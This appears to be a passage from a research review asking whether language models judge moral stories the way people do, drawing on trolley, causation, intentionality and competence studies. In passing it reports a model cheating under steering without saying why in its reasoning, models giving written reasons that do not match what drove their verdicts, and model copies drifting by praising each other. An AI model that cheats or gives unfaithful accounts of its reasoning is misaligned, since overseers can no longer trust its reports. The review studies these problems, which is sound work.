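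The evidence on intention weighting is incomplete. Sahin and colleagues found mechanisms that models use to track false beliefs, but nobody seems to have tested whether changing such a mechanism also changes how a model judges an accident. The moral foundations studies don't fill this gap, because a direction for "care" mostly indicates that a text is about suffering, whether or not the person who caused it meant to.

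### Does written reasoning show what drove the verdict?

Many models explain their moral judgements, but these explanations may not be a reliable substitute for examining the models' activations. *Reasoning or Rhetoric?* (Kasat, Singh and colleagues, 2026) compared reasons with choices in more than 600 responses from 13 models to six dilemmas. Other models sorted the reasons into psychologist Lawrence Kohlberg's six stages of moral development, which run from avoiding punishment to following universal principles. The top two stages accounted for 86% of the models' responses, compared with about 20% for people.

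The models' reasons and choices were fairly closely associated (Cramér's V = 0.61), but some models, including GPT-OSS-120B, often gave high-stage reasons for choices that Kasat and colleagues classed as lower-stage, a pattern they call "moral decoupling". The evidence is hard to interpret because Kohlberg's stages classify reasons, and people can defend the same choice with reasons from different stages. Even a close match wouldn't show that the reasons caused the choice, because a model could choose an answer first and then write a justification to fit it.

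Samway, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues (2025), in *Are Language Models Consequentialist or Deontological Moral Reasoners?*, provide a more direct reason for doubt. They gave models over 600 trolley problems and classified both the reasoning the models wrote before answering and the explanations they gave afterwards. The reasoning tended to appeal to duties, while the explanations shifted towards good outcomes. This mismatch suggests that at least one of the two is an incomplete account of what produced the verdict.

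Models can also justify answers that contradict each other. *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild Is Not Always Faithful* (2025) tested 15 leading models on pairs of logically opposite questions and found that they often wrote reasoning to support an answer they already leaned towards. Each argument could look sound by itself, and only comparing the two revealed the problem. The questions weren't about morality, but Huang's approve-or-oppose pairs would suit the same test. If a model answers "no" to both and defends each answer with a different moral principle, those principles probably didn't determine its answers.

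Written reasoning can still affect a verdict, and a researcher could test this by editing it. If the model wrote that Grace thought the powder was sugar, the researcher could change "sugar" to "poison" and let the model continue. An unchanged verdict would suggest that the sentence didn't affect it. Even if the verdict changed, it could also have causes that the model never wrote down, as with Claude's cheating under "desperate" steering.

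### What would favour shared processing?

Better evidence would come from changing a model's representation of a character's belief and finding that its verdict changes as a person's would. A researcher could build a direction for "expects to cause harm" from stories about faulty brakes, loose ladders and other dangers, none of which mention poison. They would add this direction while the model processes the stories in which Grace believes the powder is sugar. They would then ask, in separate conversations, what Grace expected, what happened to her friend and whether her act was permissible.

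| What the researcher measures | If the direction represents Grace's expectation | If it represents words associated with danger |
|---|---|---|
| Whether Grace expected harm | The answer moves towards "yes" | It changes little |
| Whether her friend died | The answer stays the same | It may move towards "yes" |
| Whether her act was permissible | The rating falls by more when the friend lives | The rating falls by a similar amount in both cases |
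| How bad a storm was that nobody caused | The rating stays the same | The storm seems worse |

The third row comes from the human ratings of the four types of harm story. Changing the agent's belief from harmless to harmful lowered permissibility ratings by 3.54 points when nobody was hurt but by only 2.19 when someone was. The researcher would have to check that the model's ratings weren't already too close to 1, the bottom of the scale, because that limit alone can produce some of this difference.

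The experiment would need a random direction for comparison and an outcome direction, built the same way as the belief direction but from stories that differ only in whether someone gets hurt. The belief direction should have more effect on what the model reports about Grace's expectations, and the outcome direction on what it reports happened to her friend. Deleting the belief direction should then bring the model's verdicts on accidental and intended poisoning closer together, and the model should still be able to report who died.

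If steering didn't change the verdict, the result would be harder to interpret. If the model's answer about what Grace expected didn't change either, the researcher probably used the wrong direction or layer, and the result wouldn't show whether the model uses her belief. If the model answered that Grace expected harm but its verdict stayed the same, that would be good evidence that it represents her belief without using it in the verdict.

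## What do differences from human data reveal about how models judge?

Steering experiments need access to a model's activations, which outside researchers don't have for closed models such as GPT-4. These researchers can still study how such a model judges by looking at its answers, and the answers that differ from people's are often the most useful.

Two methods of reaching a moral judgement may give the same verdict on most stories, so a model that matches people on those stories could be using either method. To tell which, researchers need a story on which the two methods give different verdicts. For example, a pupil who combines 2 and 2 and gets 4 may be adding or multiplying. If the same pupil combines 2 and 3 and gets 6, the mistake shows that they are multiplying.

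### Did Billy set off the alarm?

Icard and colleagues (2017) used stories of this kind to study how people judge causes. In one, a boss tells Suzy to be in a room at exactly 9am and tells Billy to stay away. Both arrive at 9am and set off a motion detector, which goes off only when it detects more than one person. People agree more strongly that Billy caused this than when the boss has allowed him to come. In a second version, one person is enough to set off the detector, and people agree less strongly that Billy caused it to go off when he was told to stay away than when he was allowed to come.

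Icard and colleagues explain both results by proposing that when someone breaks a rule, people more readily imagine that the person had obeyed it. If the detector needs two people to go off, they imagine it staying silent without Billy, so he seems to matter more. If it needs only one, they imagine Suzy setting it off anyway, so he seems to matter less.

As an example with invented numbers, suppose people imagine Billy's absence 20% of the time when he was allowed to come and 60% of the time when he wasn't. When they imagine it, they rate him 1 as a cause if his absence would have prevented the alarm and 0 if it wouldn't have. When they imagine nothing, they rate him 0.5. The table compares the resulting averages with those from a simpler method that adds 0.2 to the rating of anyone who breaks a rule.

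| Method | Two people needed: allowed → forbidden | One person enough: allowed → forbidden |
|---|---|---|
| Imagines Billy's absence | 0.6 → 0.8 | 0.4 → 0.2 |
| Blames the rule-breaker | 0.6 → 0.8 | 0.4 → 0.6 |

The first version of the story can't separate the two methods, however closely a model's ratings match people's. The second can.

Almeida and colleagues gave their four models both versions of this story and of three others. The table shows how breaking the rule changed each model's causal ratings, along with the model's overall correlation with people's responses. Brackets show 95% confidence intervals for d.

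| Model | Correlation with people | Two people needed | One person enough |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 0.68 | Higher | Higher, d = 1.20 (0.58 to 1.82) |
| Gemini Pro | 0.24 | Higher | Higher, d = 0.71 (0.08 to 1.35) |
| Llama 2 | 0.40 | Higher | Lower, d = −0.33 (−0.91 to 0.26) |
| Claude 2.1 | −0.01 | Higher, but not reliably | Lower, but not reliably, d = −0.48 (−1.44 to 0.19) |

GPT-4 had the highest correlation with people, but in the revealing case its ratings moved in the opposite direction from theirs. Claude 2.1's ratings had no overall correlation with people's but moved in the human direction in both versions. In the version where one person is enough, the intervals for Claude and Llama include zero, so neither model clearly lowered its rating of the rule-breaker. But in both models, the effect of breaking the rule differed reliably between the two versions.

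GPT-4 didn't simply blame the rule-breaker, because breaking the rule raised its ratings more when the detector needed two people. It may have combined the two methods. If m is the increase from blame and c is the effect of imagining Billy's absence, then:

effect when two people are needed = m + c

effect when one is enough = m − c

People's ratings fit a c larger than m, and GPT-4's fit the reverse. Alternatively, GPT-4 may sometimes have misread how the detector worked. A researcher could check by asking it, in a separate conversation, whether the detector would have gone off without Billy. If GPT-4 correctly answered "yes" for the one-person version but still rated Billy as more of a cause when he broke the rule, misreading would be a poor explanation.

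### Breaking stories into factors

Nie, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *MoCa*, compared people and models on many features at once. They collected 144 stories about causes and 62 moral dilemmas from 24 psychology papers, and had 25 people answer "yes" or "no" to each. Two experts labelled the features in every story, such as whether the harm was avoidable. For each feature, the team then calculated:

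Δ = average P(yes) with the feature − average P(yes) without it

The models date from 2023 or earlier, so the results are mainly of historical interest. GPT-4 matched people's answers most often, on 43% of the causal stories and 42% of the moral ones, when answers could count as "yes", "no" or ambiguous. Comparing how much each factor affected judgments revealed differences that these agreement rates don't show. People tended to name events that broke a human rule as causes more often than events that were merely unusual. One version of GPT-3.5 did the same, while a later version trained on human feedback tended to favor the merely unusual events. On moral dilemmas, only ChatGPT and GPT-4 were, like people, less likely to approve of harm by personal force, such as pushing someone.

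A model might weigh a factor differently from people because it misread the story. To check this, Nie and colleagues asked four models to each explain ten causal and ten moral answers that differed from people's. A small GPT-3 model misstated the facts in 11 of its 20 explanations, while GPT-4 misstated them in none. The sample is small and explanations can be unreliable, but the result suggests that GPT-4 mostly understood the stories and weighed the factors in them differently from people.

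A feature's apparent weight may come from something else in the same stories, because the stories came from many papers and the features were not randomly assigned to them. This may explain why no model in *MoCa* clearly preferred harm as a side effect to harm as a means. *Procedural Dilemma Generation for Evaluating Moral Reasoning in Humans and Language Models*, which varied the features systematically, found that GPT-4 and Claude 2 did make this distinction.

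An average can also hide an interaction. In the invented numbers for Billy, breaking the rule raises people's ratings by 0.2 in one version and lowers them by 0.2 in the other, so Δ is zero, as it would be for a model that ignored rules entirely.

### Consequences, norms and inaction

The same problem affects trolley dilemmas. Researchers often call a person "utilitarian" for agreeing to kill one person to save five. In *Beyond Trolleyology*, Gawronski and Ng (2024) point out that someone might agree because they care a lot about the five, because they care little about the rule against killing, or because they generally prefer to act. For example, people high in psychopathy agree more often, but probably not because they care more about the five.

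The CNI model separates these possibilities with three numbers between 0 and 1. C is sensitivity to consequences, N is sensitivity to moral norms, and I is a general preference for inaction. With probability C, the answer follows the consequences. If it doesn't, then with probability N it follows the norm. If it follows neither, the person chooses inaction with probability I. When a norm forbids an act that would do more good than harm:

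P(action) = C + (1 − C)(1 − N)(1 − I)

When the forbidden act would do more harm than good, consequences no longer favour it, and the first term drops out:

P(action) = (1 − C)(1 − N)(1 − I)

When a norm *requires* the act, (1 − C)N is added to each formula.

In one set of dilemmas, you run a hospital where a foreign student has caught a virus. In two versions, a medicine would stop the virus from spreading but kill the student. In the other two, she will die unless you take her out of quarantine and send her home, which risks spreading the virus. In each pair, the virus kills children and older people in one version and only causes stomach cramps in the other. The table shows how often three imaginary respondents would act.

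| Would you...? | C = 0.4, N = 1 | C = 0, N = 0, I = 0.6 | C = 0, N = 0.2, I = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Give the medicine, if the virus is deadly | 0.40 | 0.40 | 0.40 |
| Give the medicine, if it causes cramps | 0 | 0.40 | 0.40 |
| Send the student home, if it causes cramps | 1.00 | 0.40 | 0.60 |
| Send the student home, if it is deadly | 0.60 | 0.40 | 0.60 |

The first row is the usual trolley-style dilemma, and all three respondents give the same result. The first respondent weighs consequences and otherwise always obeys the norm. The second ignores both consequences and norms, and mostly does nothing. The third has a slight respect for norms. The second row distinguishes the first respondent from the second, but only the last two rows distinguish the second from the third.

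Researchers can estimate C and N from the answers. If p₁ to p₄ are the values in the rows, in order, then C = p₁ − p₂ and N = (p₃ − p₁) / (1 − C). C should also equal p₃ − p₄, and if the two estimates of C differ widely, the CNI model doesn't describe the answers well.

Psychologists disagree about what the numbers mean. Liu and Liao (2021), in *CAN Algorithm*, object that in the CNI model people consider consequences first and norms second, whereas a dilemma feels difficult because people consider both at once. Their alternative, which has no such order, gives the first respondent an N of 0.6 instead of 1. Comparing people with a language model therefore requires the same formula for both. I is also the least stable of the three numbers. When people took the test twice, a month apart, their scores correlated at 0.41 for I, 0.81 for C and 0.84 for N.

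Half of the questions put to a language model should ask whether it would refrain from acting, because otherwise the yes-no bias would distort the estimate of I. Very firm views can also make I impossible to estimate. When N is 1, the model's answers never depend on I, so collecting more of them doesn't help.

### Do groups of models change their minds as human groups do?

Human groups are more willing than individuals to break a moral rule for the greater good. Rokosz, Białek and colleagues (2025) used the CNI approach to find out why in *Moral-dilemma judgments by individuals and groups*. According to *Many LLMs Are More Utilitarian Than One* (Keshmirian, Baltaji and colleagues, 2025), the reason was that groups were more sensitive to consequences, while their respect for norms did not drop and their preference for action did not increase.

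Keshmirian and colleagues tested six language models, including GPT-4.1 and Llama 3.3, for the same shift. A model either rated a decision alone, from 1 (completely unacceptable) to 7 (completely acceptable), or discussed it for six rounds with one or two copies of itself and then rated it privately. In dilemmas about direct personal harm, all six models gave higher ratings after discussion, though GPT-4.1 did so reliably only in groups of three. Across the models, discussion multiplied the odds of a higher rating by about 1.8. Ratings did not change significantly in dilemmas about indirect harm.

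The groups of models therefore behaved like human groups, but Keshmirian and colleagues conclude that the underlying reasons differ, with some models becoming more impartial and others less sensitive to norms. Their evidence is weak, because they compared average ratings for each type of CNI dilemma and didn't report estimates of C, N and I.

With all models pooled, ratings rose significantly only when the action both did more good than harm and followed the norm. They read this as greater sensitivity to consequences, as in people. But the formula for that type of dilemma simplifies to:

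P(action) = 1 − (1 − C)(1 − N)I

Higher ratings in this type of dilemma could come from an increase in C, an increase in N or a decrease in I, so the ratings alone can't show which of these changes happened.

The results for individual models are also hard to interpret. The text reports that discussion made models more impartial, meaning more inclined to give everyone's welfare equal weight. Yet in the table, the change in impartiality is negative for five of the six models, and the change in acceptance of direct harm is positive for five. If positive numbers mean an increase, as they do in the paper's main results, most of the models became more tolerant of harm but not more impartial. The shift is well supported, but it is still unclear whether models and people shift for different reasons.

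The discussions may also have changed the ratings for reasons unrelated to morality. In a sample discussion, a parent must hand over one of two children for lethal experiments or lose both. The first copy rates handing over a child 2, the second gives 3, and the ratings climb to 6 as each copy praises the other's reasoning and builds on it. Models that readily agree with each other could drift toward whatever view the first few replies favor. A researcher could test this by starting some discussions with a strong argument against the act. The groups also wrote much more before their final ratings, so another useful control would be to have a single model reconsider six times alone.

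### Which details change a verdict?

Sauter and Schirmer (2026), in *On the Context Sensitivity of LLM Moral Judgment*, compared changes in judgement directly. They took 302 dilemmas about breaking a moral rule and, where it made sense, added one of three details: the good that breaking the rule would do, a vivid description of suffering, or a close relationship with the person affected. For each detail, they measured how much more often a respondent chose to break the rule.

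Nearly all of the 22 models shifted towards breaking the rule, mostly by 5 to 15 percentage points. On average, they shifted most when the prompt spelled out the consequences. In a survey of 132 people, relationships had the largest effect (12.2 points), followed by suffering (10.5) and consequences (8.3).

The human order is uncertain, so this apparent difference in what models and people care about may not be real. If the 132 people were split evenly, only about 33 read each version of a dilemma. The 3.9-point gap between relationships and consequences would then have a standard error of about 3 points, by a rough calculation. People also saw only 20 of the dilemmas, while the models' averages cover the full set.

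A model's agreement with people on the original dilemmas poorly predicted whether it shifted on the same dilemmas as they did. GPT-4o-mini agreed with people on 65% of the originals, and OpenHermes, a small open model, agreed on 35%. But OpenHermes's shifts correlated more strongly with people's when the added detail was about consequences (0.52 versus 0.40) or suffering (0.61 versus 0.50). With 20 dilemmas, a correlation below about 0.45 is hard to distinguish from zero, so these figures are too imprecise to rank the models.

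All three details gave a reason to break the rule, so a model that leaned towards whichever option the prompt made sound better would shift in the same way as one that weighed the new information. Adding reasons to keep the rule, or details that sound important but are irrelevant to the choice, would be informative.

*Moral Safety in LLMs* (2026) reports that adding a description of the consequences left between 73% and 97% of each model's decisions unchanged. This is compatible with the shifts above, because a modest change in probability often isn't enough to reverse a decision.

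### Does more reasoning make models more utilitarian?

Pfeffer, Krügel and Uhl (2025), in *Does a Smarter ChatGPT Become More Utilitarian?*, asked two OpenAI models from 2024 about the trolley and footbridge dilemmas 1,000 times each. GPT-4o recommended diverting the trolley in 41.5% of replies, and o1-mini, which reasons before answering, did so in 99.2%. GPT-4o recommended pushing the man off the footbridge in 0% of replies and o1-mini in 40.1%, even though o1-mini refused to answer a third of the time.

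Pfeffer and colleagues describe this as a utilitarian shift. But in both dilemmas a norm forbids a beneficial act, as in the first row of the hospital table, so the change could come from a higher C, a lower N, a lower I or a weaker tendency to answer "no". The prompts also named the dilemmas, beginning with "You know the Trolley Problem", so o1-mini may have been better at recalling what people usually say about them.

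The two models also differ in ways other than reasoning. Sauter and Schirmer made a cleaner comparison by switching reasoning on in models that allow it, and found only marginal differences in how the models responded to context. In their study, newer models from OpenAI and Anthropic responded less to context than older ones, while newer Llama and DeepSeek models responded more. Neither greater capability nor more reasoning seems to change responsiveness to context in the same direction for all models.

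*Thinking About Reasons for One’s Choices Increases Sensitivity to Moral Norms* found that reflecting on reasons raises people's sensitivity to norms (N). If reasoning had only this effect on a model, it should make the model less willing to push the man, but o1-mini, which reasons before answering, was more willing than GPT-4o. Testing one model on all four types of dilemma, with reasoning on and off, would show whether reasoning lowers its N or raises its sensitivity to consequences (C) by enough to outweigh a higher N.

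### When a difference is uninformative

Some differences arise because people and models answered different questions. *Machine Behavior in Relational Moral Dilemmas* (2026) asks models separately whether it is right to report someone's wrongdoing, whether people do report it, and what the model itself would do. A person can sensibly answer "yes" to the first question and "no" to the second. A mismatch between people's answers about what is right and a model's prediction of what people do would therefore reveal nothing about how the model makes moral judgements.

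Differences between samples also make gaps between models and humans hard to interpret. *Comparing AI and human moral reasoning* (Barabadi, Fotuhabadi and colleagues, 2026) compared ChatGPT and Claude with 1,675 Iranians from earlier studies, most of them Muslim, who had answered in Persian, English or Arabic. Participants answered "yes" or "no" to some dilemmas and rated three options from 1 to 7 for others. Both models switched between utilitarian and rule-based answers from one dilemma to the next, a finding that doesn't depend on the human data. But a gap between the models and these participants could come from culture, language or question format, as well as from how the models judge.

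Chance can also produce a mismatch between a model and the human data. *MoCa* counted a story as ambiguous if between 40% and 60% of its 25 participants answered "yes". If the wider population were evenly split on a story, a sample of 25 would still fall outside that range about 23% of the time, and a model that correctly treated the story as ambiguous would then count as disagreeing with people. Researchers can estimate how often this happens by giving the same stories to a second group of people. Only differences larger than those between the two human groups need to be explained by how the model judges.

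## When can a model and a person be said to share moral cognition?

"Moral cognition" can refer to the judgements someone reaches, the way they reach them, or what happens in their brain as they do so. A claim that a model shares moral cognition with people needs different evidence in each case. Even if a model's answers to moral stories differed from people's no more than two groups of people differ from each other, the model could have little else in common with them.

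### Three levels of one judgement

In 1982 the neuroscientist David Marr proposed that scientists can explain an information-processing system at three levels. The computational level is the problem the system solves, the algorithmic level is the representations and steps the system uses to solve it, and the implementation level is the physical machinery that carries out those steps. *Levels of Analysis for Large Language Models* (Ku, Campbell and colleagues, 2025) applies the scheme to models. The table applies it to the case of Grace, who put a white substance in her friend's coffee.

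| Level | Blaming Grace | What would show that a model shares it |
|---|---|---|
| Computational | Deciding how much blame she deserves, given what she meant, what she caused and what happened | Its ratings change as people's do across many new stories, including odd ones |
| Algorithmic | Working out what she believed, tracing the death to the coffee, and combining the two | It represents the same things and combines them in the same way, so that changing one of them changes its verdict as it would change a person's |
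| Implementation | Neurons in a person, arithmetic on computer chips in a model | The same physical parts, which no model has |

The dispute is therefore about the first two rows.

Even at the computational level, a model and a person can give the same answers without solving quite the same problem. People blame each other to discourage harm, among other purposes, whereas developers train a base model to predict text. Ku and colleagues point out that researchers understand this training objective well and can derive predictions from it. For example, a model should do better when the right answer is common text, even in tasks where its frequency shouldn't matter. GPT-4 counted the letters in a list with 97% accuracy when the answer was 30 but only 17% when it was 29, presumably because people write "30" more often.

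GPT-4 is an old model, but the same kind of test would work for blame. A researcher could pair two stories in which people assign equal blame. One story would call for a verdict that writers often give, such as condemning a drunk driver, and the other would call for a rarer verdict. If a model's errors tended towards the common verdict, text prediction would still be affecting its moral answers.

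Behaviour can also give clues about the algorithmic level. Ku and colleagues describe image-processing models that, like people, sometimes combine the colour of one object with the shape of another. Such errors suggest that a system represents colour and shape separately and handles several objects at once. A moral version of this test could use a story with two characters, only one of whom knows about the poison. If models and people both attributed this knowledge to the wrong character more often when the characters were more alike, they might track who knows what in a similar way.

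Another method is to compare judgements of similarity. When researchers asked models to rate the similarity of musical notes, the ratings formed a spiral in which notes an octave apart lie close together, as people's ratings do. Researchers could collect similarity ratings for Grace's four acts too. If people placed her failed poisoning next to the successful one, while a model placed the fatal accident there, the two would be organising the acts differently even if their blame ratings agreed. A match would be weaker evidence, because the models in the music study learned from text alone a structure that people get from hearing.

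Marr's algorithmic and implementation levels are hard to separate in a neural network, as Ku and colleagues acknowledge, because the network's procedure exists only in its learned weights. In ordinary software, a programmer writes the procedure and a chip runs it. Ku and colleagues list activation patching as a method for the implementation level, yet patching in a different belief for Grace would test a claim about procedure. They also mention the view that many aspects of human behaviour may have no functional explanation. If that were true of blame, people might have no simple procedure for a model to share.

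### The same answers from different procedures

The next table shows the blame that three invented procedures would assign to Grace.

| Story | Adds 2 for meaning harm and 1 for a death | Adds 2 for meaning harm and 1 for a death she caused | Looks up a stored answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| She adds sugar and her friend lives | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| She mistakes poison for sugar and her friend dies | 1 | 1 | 1 |
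| She mistakes sugar for poison and her friend lives | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| She knowingly adds poison and her friend dies | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| She mistakes sugar for poison and her friend dies in an unrelated gas leak | 3 | 2 | No answer |

All three procedures produce the same ratings for the usual four stories, so collecting more ratings of those stories would never distinguish them. None of the three seems to be the one people use. In Cushman's welding story, people assigned less blame to someone who tried and failed to hurt her partner if he then got hurt some other way. By that pattern, they should give Grace less than 2 in the last row.

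In *Psychologism and Behaviorism* (1981), Block described an extreme version of the stored-answer case. He imagined programmers who list every possible typed conversation of up to an hour in which one side's replies are sensible, perhaps choosing replies that his Aunt Bertha would give. When someone types a sentence, the machine finds the conversations that begin with it, picks one and prints the next line. It repeats the search after each new sentence, matching everything said so far. Asked about Grace, it would answer as Aunt Bertha would. Block concluded that it nevertheless "has the intelligence of a toaster", because the programmers had done all the thinking in advance. Whether behaviour is intelligent therefore depends partly on what produces it.

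Nobody could build this machine, because on Block's rough figures of 10¹⁵ meaningful sentences and 100 sentences in an hour, it would need (10¹⁵)¹⁰⁰ = 10¹⁵⁰⁰ conversations, far more than the number of particles in the universe. Block replied that the machine only has to be logically possible, because his target was a definition of intelligence as the capacity to respond sensibly. *Behaviorism and psychologism*, a later reply to Block, argues that the nature of the machine's linguistic behaviour is decisive, not the nature of its inner processes.

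A lookup table of moral judgments is logically possible, but it would be too large for a real model to store. Suppose a researcher writes a story template with ten slots and 100 ways to fill each one. That gives 10²⁰ stories, and a model with a trillion (10¹²) parameters couldn't store a separate answer for each. If the model did well on a random sample, it would have to be using some shorter procedure. But that procedure could be as crude as "say yes if the side effect is bad", so ruling out a lookup table doesn't show that the model uses the human procedure.

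A model may also use memory and a general procedure together. *Anthropocentric bias in language model evaluation* (Millière and Rathkopf, 2024) describes small networks that learned a general method for clock arithmetic while still holding memorised answers. Those answers interfered with the method until later training removed them. A chatbot could likewise have both a general way of judging side effects and a stored answer to the chairman story.

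### What linguists conclude from matching behaviour

Linguists are having a similar argument about grammar. Futrell and Mahowald argued in an article that language models can inform the study of human language. Their *You Can't Fight in Here! This is BBS!* (2026) replies to other researchers' commentaries on that article.

In one commentary, Resnik imagines aliens who learn to produce language by reading everything ever written, and asks why anyone would expect the mechanisms in their brains to correspond to ours. He points out that sharks find prey by sensing electricity and dolphins by listening for echoes. In another commentary, Nair and Phillips accept that models can help predict which sentences people find difficult, but say that working out the mental steps of reading them is a separate project.

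Futrell and Mahowald agree that similar mechanisms are possible but not guaranteed. They are more optimistic about finding them, partly because networks trained to recognise images have shown striking parallels with the human visual system. They also argue that finding different mechanisms would still be informative, just as a dolphin scientist who could examine shark brains would learn a lot about catching prey, including which parts of the dolphin's method are optional.

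The two sides disagree partly about the contravariance principle, roughly the idea that harder tasks have fewer possible solutions, so systems that succeed at them are more likely to work alike. Resnik doubts that it applies to language, which he thinks breaks down into very different subproblems. Even if the principle applies to grammar, it gives little support to claims about the side-effect asymmetry, because the two versions of the chairman story differ mainly in one word, and a model needs only that word to give the typical human answers. Keeping track of who knew what through a long story is much harder, so a match between model and human answers on that task would be better evidence of a shared procedure.

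Futrell and Mahowald also defend a looser kind of explanation, which they take from the philosopher Daniel Dennett. You believe that the moon is not made of cheese, though you may never have thought about it, so there is probably nothing in your head that consistently corresponds to that belief. Saying that you have the belief still helps predict what you will do. "This model weighs intentions" might be true in the same way, even if nobody finds a part of the network that does the weighing. But a claim this loose doesn't describe the model at the algorithmic level, because it would be equally true of systems that weigh intentions by quite different means.

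### The facsimile problem

In *A roadmap for evaluating moral competence in large language models* (*Nature*, 2026), Haas, Bridgers and colleagues distinguish moral performance from moral competence. A model performs well if its outputs are morally appropriate, but it is competent only if it produces them on the basis of morally relevant considerations. A model may imitate moral reasoning without understanding it, which they call the facsimile problem.

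They propose two kinds of test, adversarial ones meant to expose imitation and confirmatory ones meant to find positive signs of competence. UAB Reporter (2026), a news service of co-author Joshua May's university, describes some of the details. Researchers would write cases that can't have been in the models' training data, such as an odd family relationship created by artificial insemination. They would ask about the same case in different words and formats, because some models have given opposite answers to identical questions when the format changed from multiple choice to a brief open reply. They would also vary many details of each case, some relevant and some not. For example, planning a surprise party usually makes it fine to lie to your spouse, but the day of the week makes no difference.

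May doesn't think current systems are morally competent, though he says future ones might be. Haas and colleagues also raise the problem that morality varies between cultures, so tests can't rely on a single answer key, however clever their questions are.

These tests would improve on most existing work. *Beyond Verdicts* (Snoswell, Kilov and Lazar, 2026) surveyed 69 papers that evaluate the moral abilities of models. Of these, 52 compared the model's judgements with a reference standard, such as the verdicts of experts or paid volunteers, while only 28 checked whether its judgements were consistent. Almost all used scenarios in which someone had already picked out the relevant facts, and just one made the model find them in a stream of raw information.

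Passing every test that Haas and colleagues propose wouldn't show that a model judges as people do, because competence and resemblance to human judgment need separate tests. A model that ignored whether a side effect was good or bad when deciding if it was intentional would lack the asymmetry found in human judgments, yet it might be perfectly competent, and some philosophers would say more competent than we are. Another model might reproduce the asymmetry because it shares a human error.

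### A more optimistic reanalysis

*MoReBench* (2025), one of the larger attempts to look beyond verdicts, scores a model's analysis of a dilemma against a checklist of points written by professional philosophers. Strong models have typically scored only about 60% to 75%. Zhu and Lazar (2026) argue in *Are LLMs Bad at Moral Reasoning?* that these scores understate how well the models reason.

The philosophers had written checklists, whereas the models had written essays, and a good essay doesn't mention everything relevant. So Zhu and Lazar had models write checklists too. On 100 dilemmas, the checklists from Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro covered between 83.6% and 89.0% of the philosophers' points, weighted by importance. Zhu and Lazar also found that 44% of the philosophers' criteria broke the benchmark's rule that a criterion should reflect what most good answers would include.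 After two models rewrote those criteria in more general terms, the average score of 13 models' essays rose from 70.9 to 89.3.

The reanalysis is good evidence that the low scores were partly an artefact, but weaker evidence of good moral reasoning, because the new measures hardly distinguish strong models from weak ones. Mistral 7B, a small model from 2023, covered 85.7% of the philosophers' points, more than Gemini 2.5 Pro. After the rewriting, Gemma 3 4B scored 89.0 and the far larger Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 88.9. Perhaps small models reason about these dilemmas as well as large ones do, or perhaps a checklist of stock considerations, such as who will be affected and what the alternatives are, matches most of what a philosopher would write about any dilemma. A simple control would be to score each model's checklist against the philosophers' checklist for a different dilemma. If it still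 covered, say, 60% of the points, much of the original match would come from generic points.

Zhu and Lazar say that their results don't settle whether models make judgements for the right reasons. A model could list "what Grace believed" as a consideration and then give a verdict that doesn't depend on it. Researchers could check by having the model list the relevant facts in one conversation, then changing those facts one at a time in separate conversations to see which affect its verdict.

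### Functionalists, sceptics and human-centred standards

Functionalists hold that a mental state is defined by its causal role, meaning what causes it and what it causes, regardless of what it is made of. On this view, a model could share part of a person's moral cognition if it had a state that arises when the text reveals what Grace believed, combines with a state about what happened to her friend, and changes the model's verdict the way a person's belief about Grace would change theirs. Researchers can test for such states by intervening on a model's activations.

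How much this shows depends on how finely the causal roles are described. The description "combines belief with outcome" fits both people and every adding procedure in the table above, whereas "lowers blame for a failed attempt when the victim comes to harm some other way" fits far fewer systems. A functionalist who says that people and models share an organisation should say how detailed the shared part is.

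Some philosophers would deny that even a detailed match in functional organisation is enough for shared moral cognition. Block describes a body run by a network of tiny people who imitate the functional organisation of a real person. If that system has no mind, as he suspects, then a system can have the right functional organisation without having a mind. Someone persuaded by this example could accept every experimental result about a model and still deny that it understands anything, so experiments can settle only whether the model shares a person's functional organisation.

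Other sceptics explain the match as imitation. Their best argument is that developers train models to reproduce human text, so we should expect human-like answers whatever procedure produces them. That weakens behaviour as evidence, but it doesn't show that the procedure is shallow. As Futrell and Mahowald point out, people learn language from sounds, and nobody concludes that they can represent only sounds. Similarly, a model that learned from strings of words may represent more than strings, including what Grace believed.

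Millière and Rathkopf warn against the opposite mistake of holding models to human standards without good reason. One of the two forms they describe, auxiliary oversight, is treating every failure as a lack of ability when something about the test may have caused it, as the rating scale may have done for base models. In one study of grammar, people did better than language models on complicated nested sentences, but only the people had received instructions, practice and feedback. When another researcher gave models a few examples first, the models did as well as people or better.

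The other form is mechanistic chauvinism, the assumption that a procedure unlike ours can't be real competence. A model can add if it uses a general method, even one unfamiliar to us, but not if it has only memorised a list of sums. In *Thinking beyond the anthropomorphic paradigm benefits LLM research*, Ibrahim and Cheng (2025) similarly question whether researchers should evaluate models on benchmarks originally meant for humans.

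A related mistake is to compare models with idealised people. Millière notes that researchers tend to excuse human errors as slips but treat a model's errors as evidence that it lacks competence. For example, a model may seem to lack a real view because it answers "no" to both of Huang's approve-or-oppose questions. Yet half of the people who rated all of Sytsma and colleagues' statements about the chairman also contradicted themselves.

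These warnings are sound, but they concern whether a model is *competent*. Someone who claims that models *share* human moral cognition has chosen the human procedure as the standard, so it isn't chauvinism to hold the claim to that standard. Block imagines Martians who trade with us, write for our journals and enjoy our films, but turn out to process information quite differently. He says it would be crude chauvinism to call them unintelligent. It would still be false to say that they think the way we do.

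### The side-effect asymmetry, level by level

The evidence on the side-effect asymmetry supports some claims of sharing much better than others.

| Level | Claim | Evidence | Does it support the claim? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Computational | Fine-tuned models call bad side effects intentional more readily than good ones, as people do | Four chatbots on the chairman story and six open models on 80 other stories | Yes, for those models |
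| Computational | Models respond to side effects just as people do | The open models' gaps ranged from about half the human gap to almost twice its size | No |
| Algorithmic | Models reach their answers as people do | Neither the human nor the model procedure is known | Not yet |
| Implementation | Models and people use the same machinery | They don't | No |

The algorithmic claim, that a model uses the same procedure as people, doesn't yet have a definite meaning because psychologists disagree about what that procedure is. *Two Distinct Moral Mechanisms for Ascribing and Denying Intentionality* (2015) uses behavioural and brain evidence to argue that the asymmetry has two sources. Emotion leads people to call harmful side effects intentional, while thinking about what is statistically normal leads them to deny that helpful ones are. But *Cold Side-Effect Effect* (2017) reports that emotion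 doesn't explain how moral considerations influence these judgements. *The Dual Process model* (2025) lists other possible explanations, including an earlier moral judgement and the agent's state of mind.

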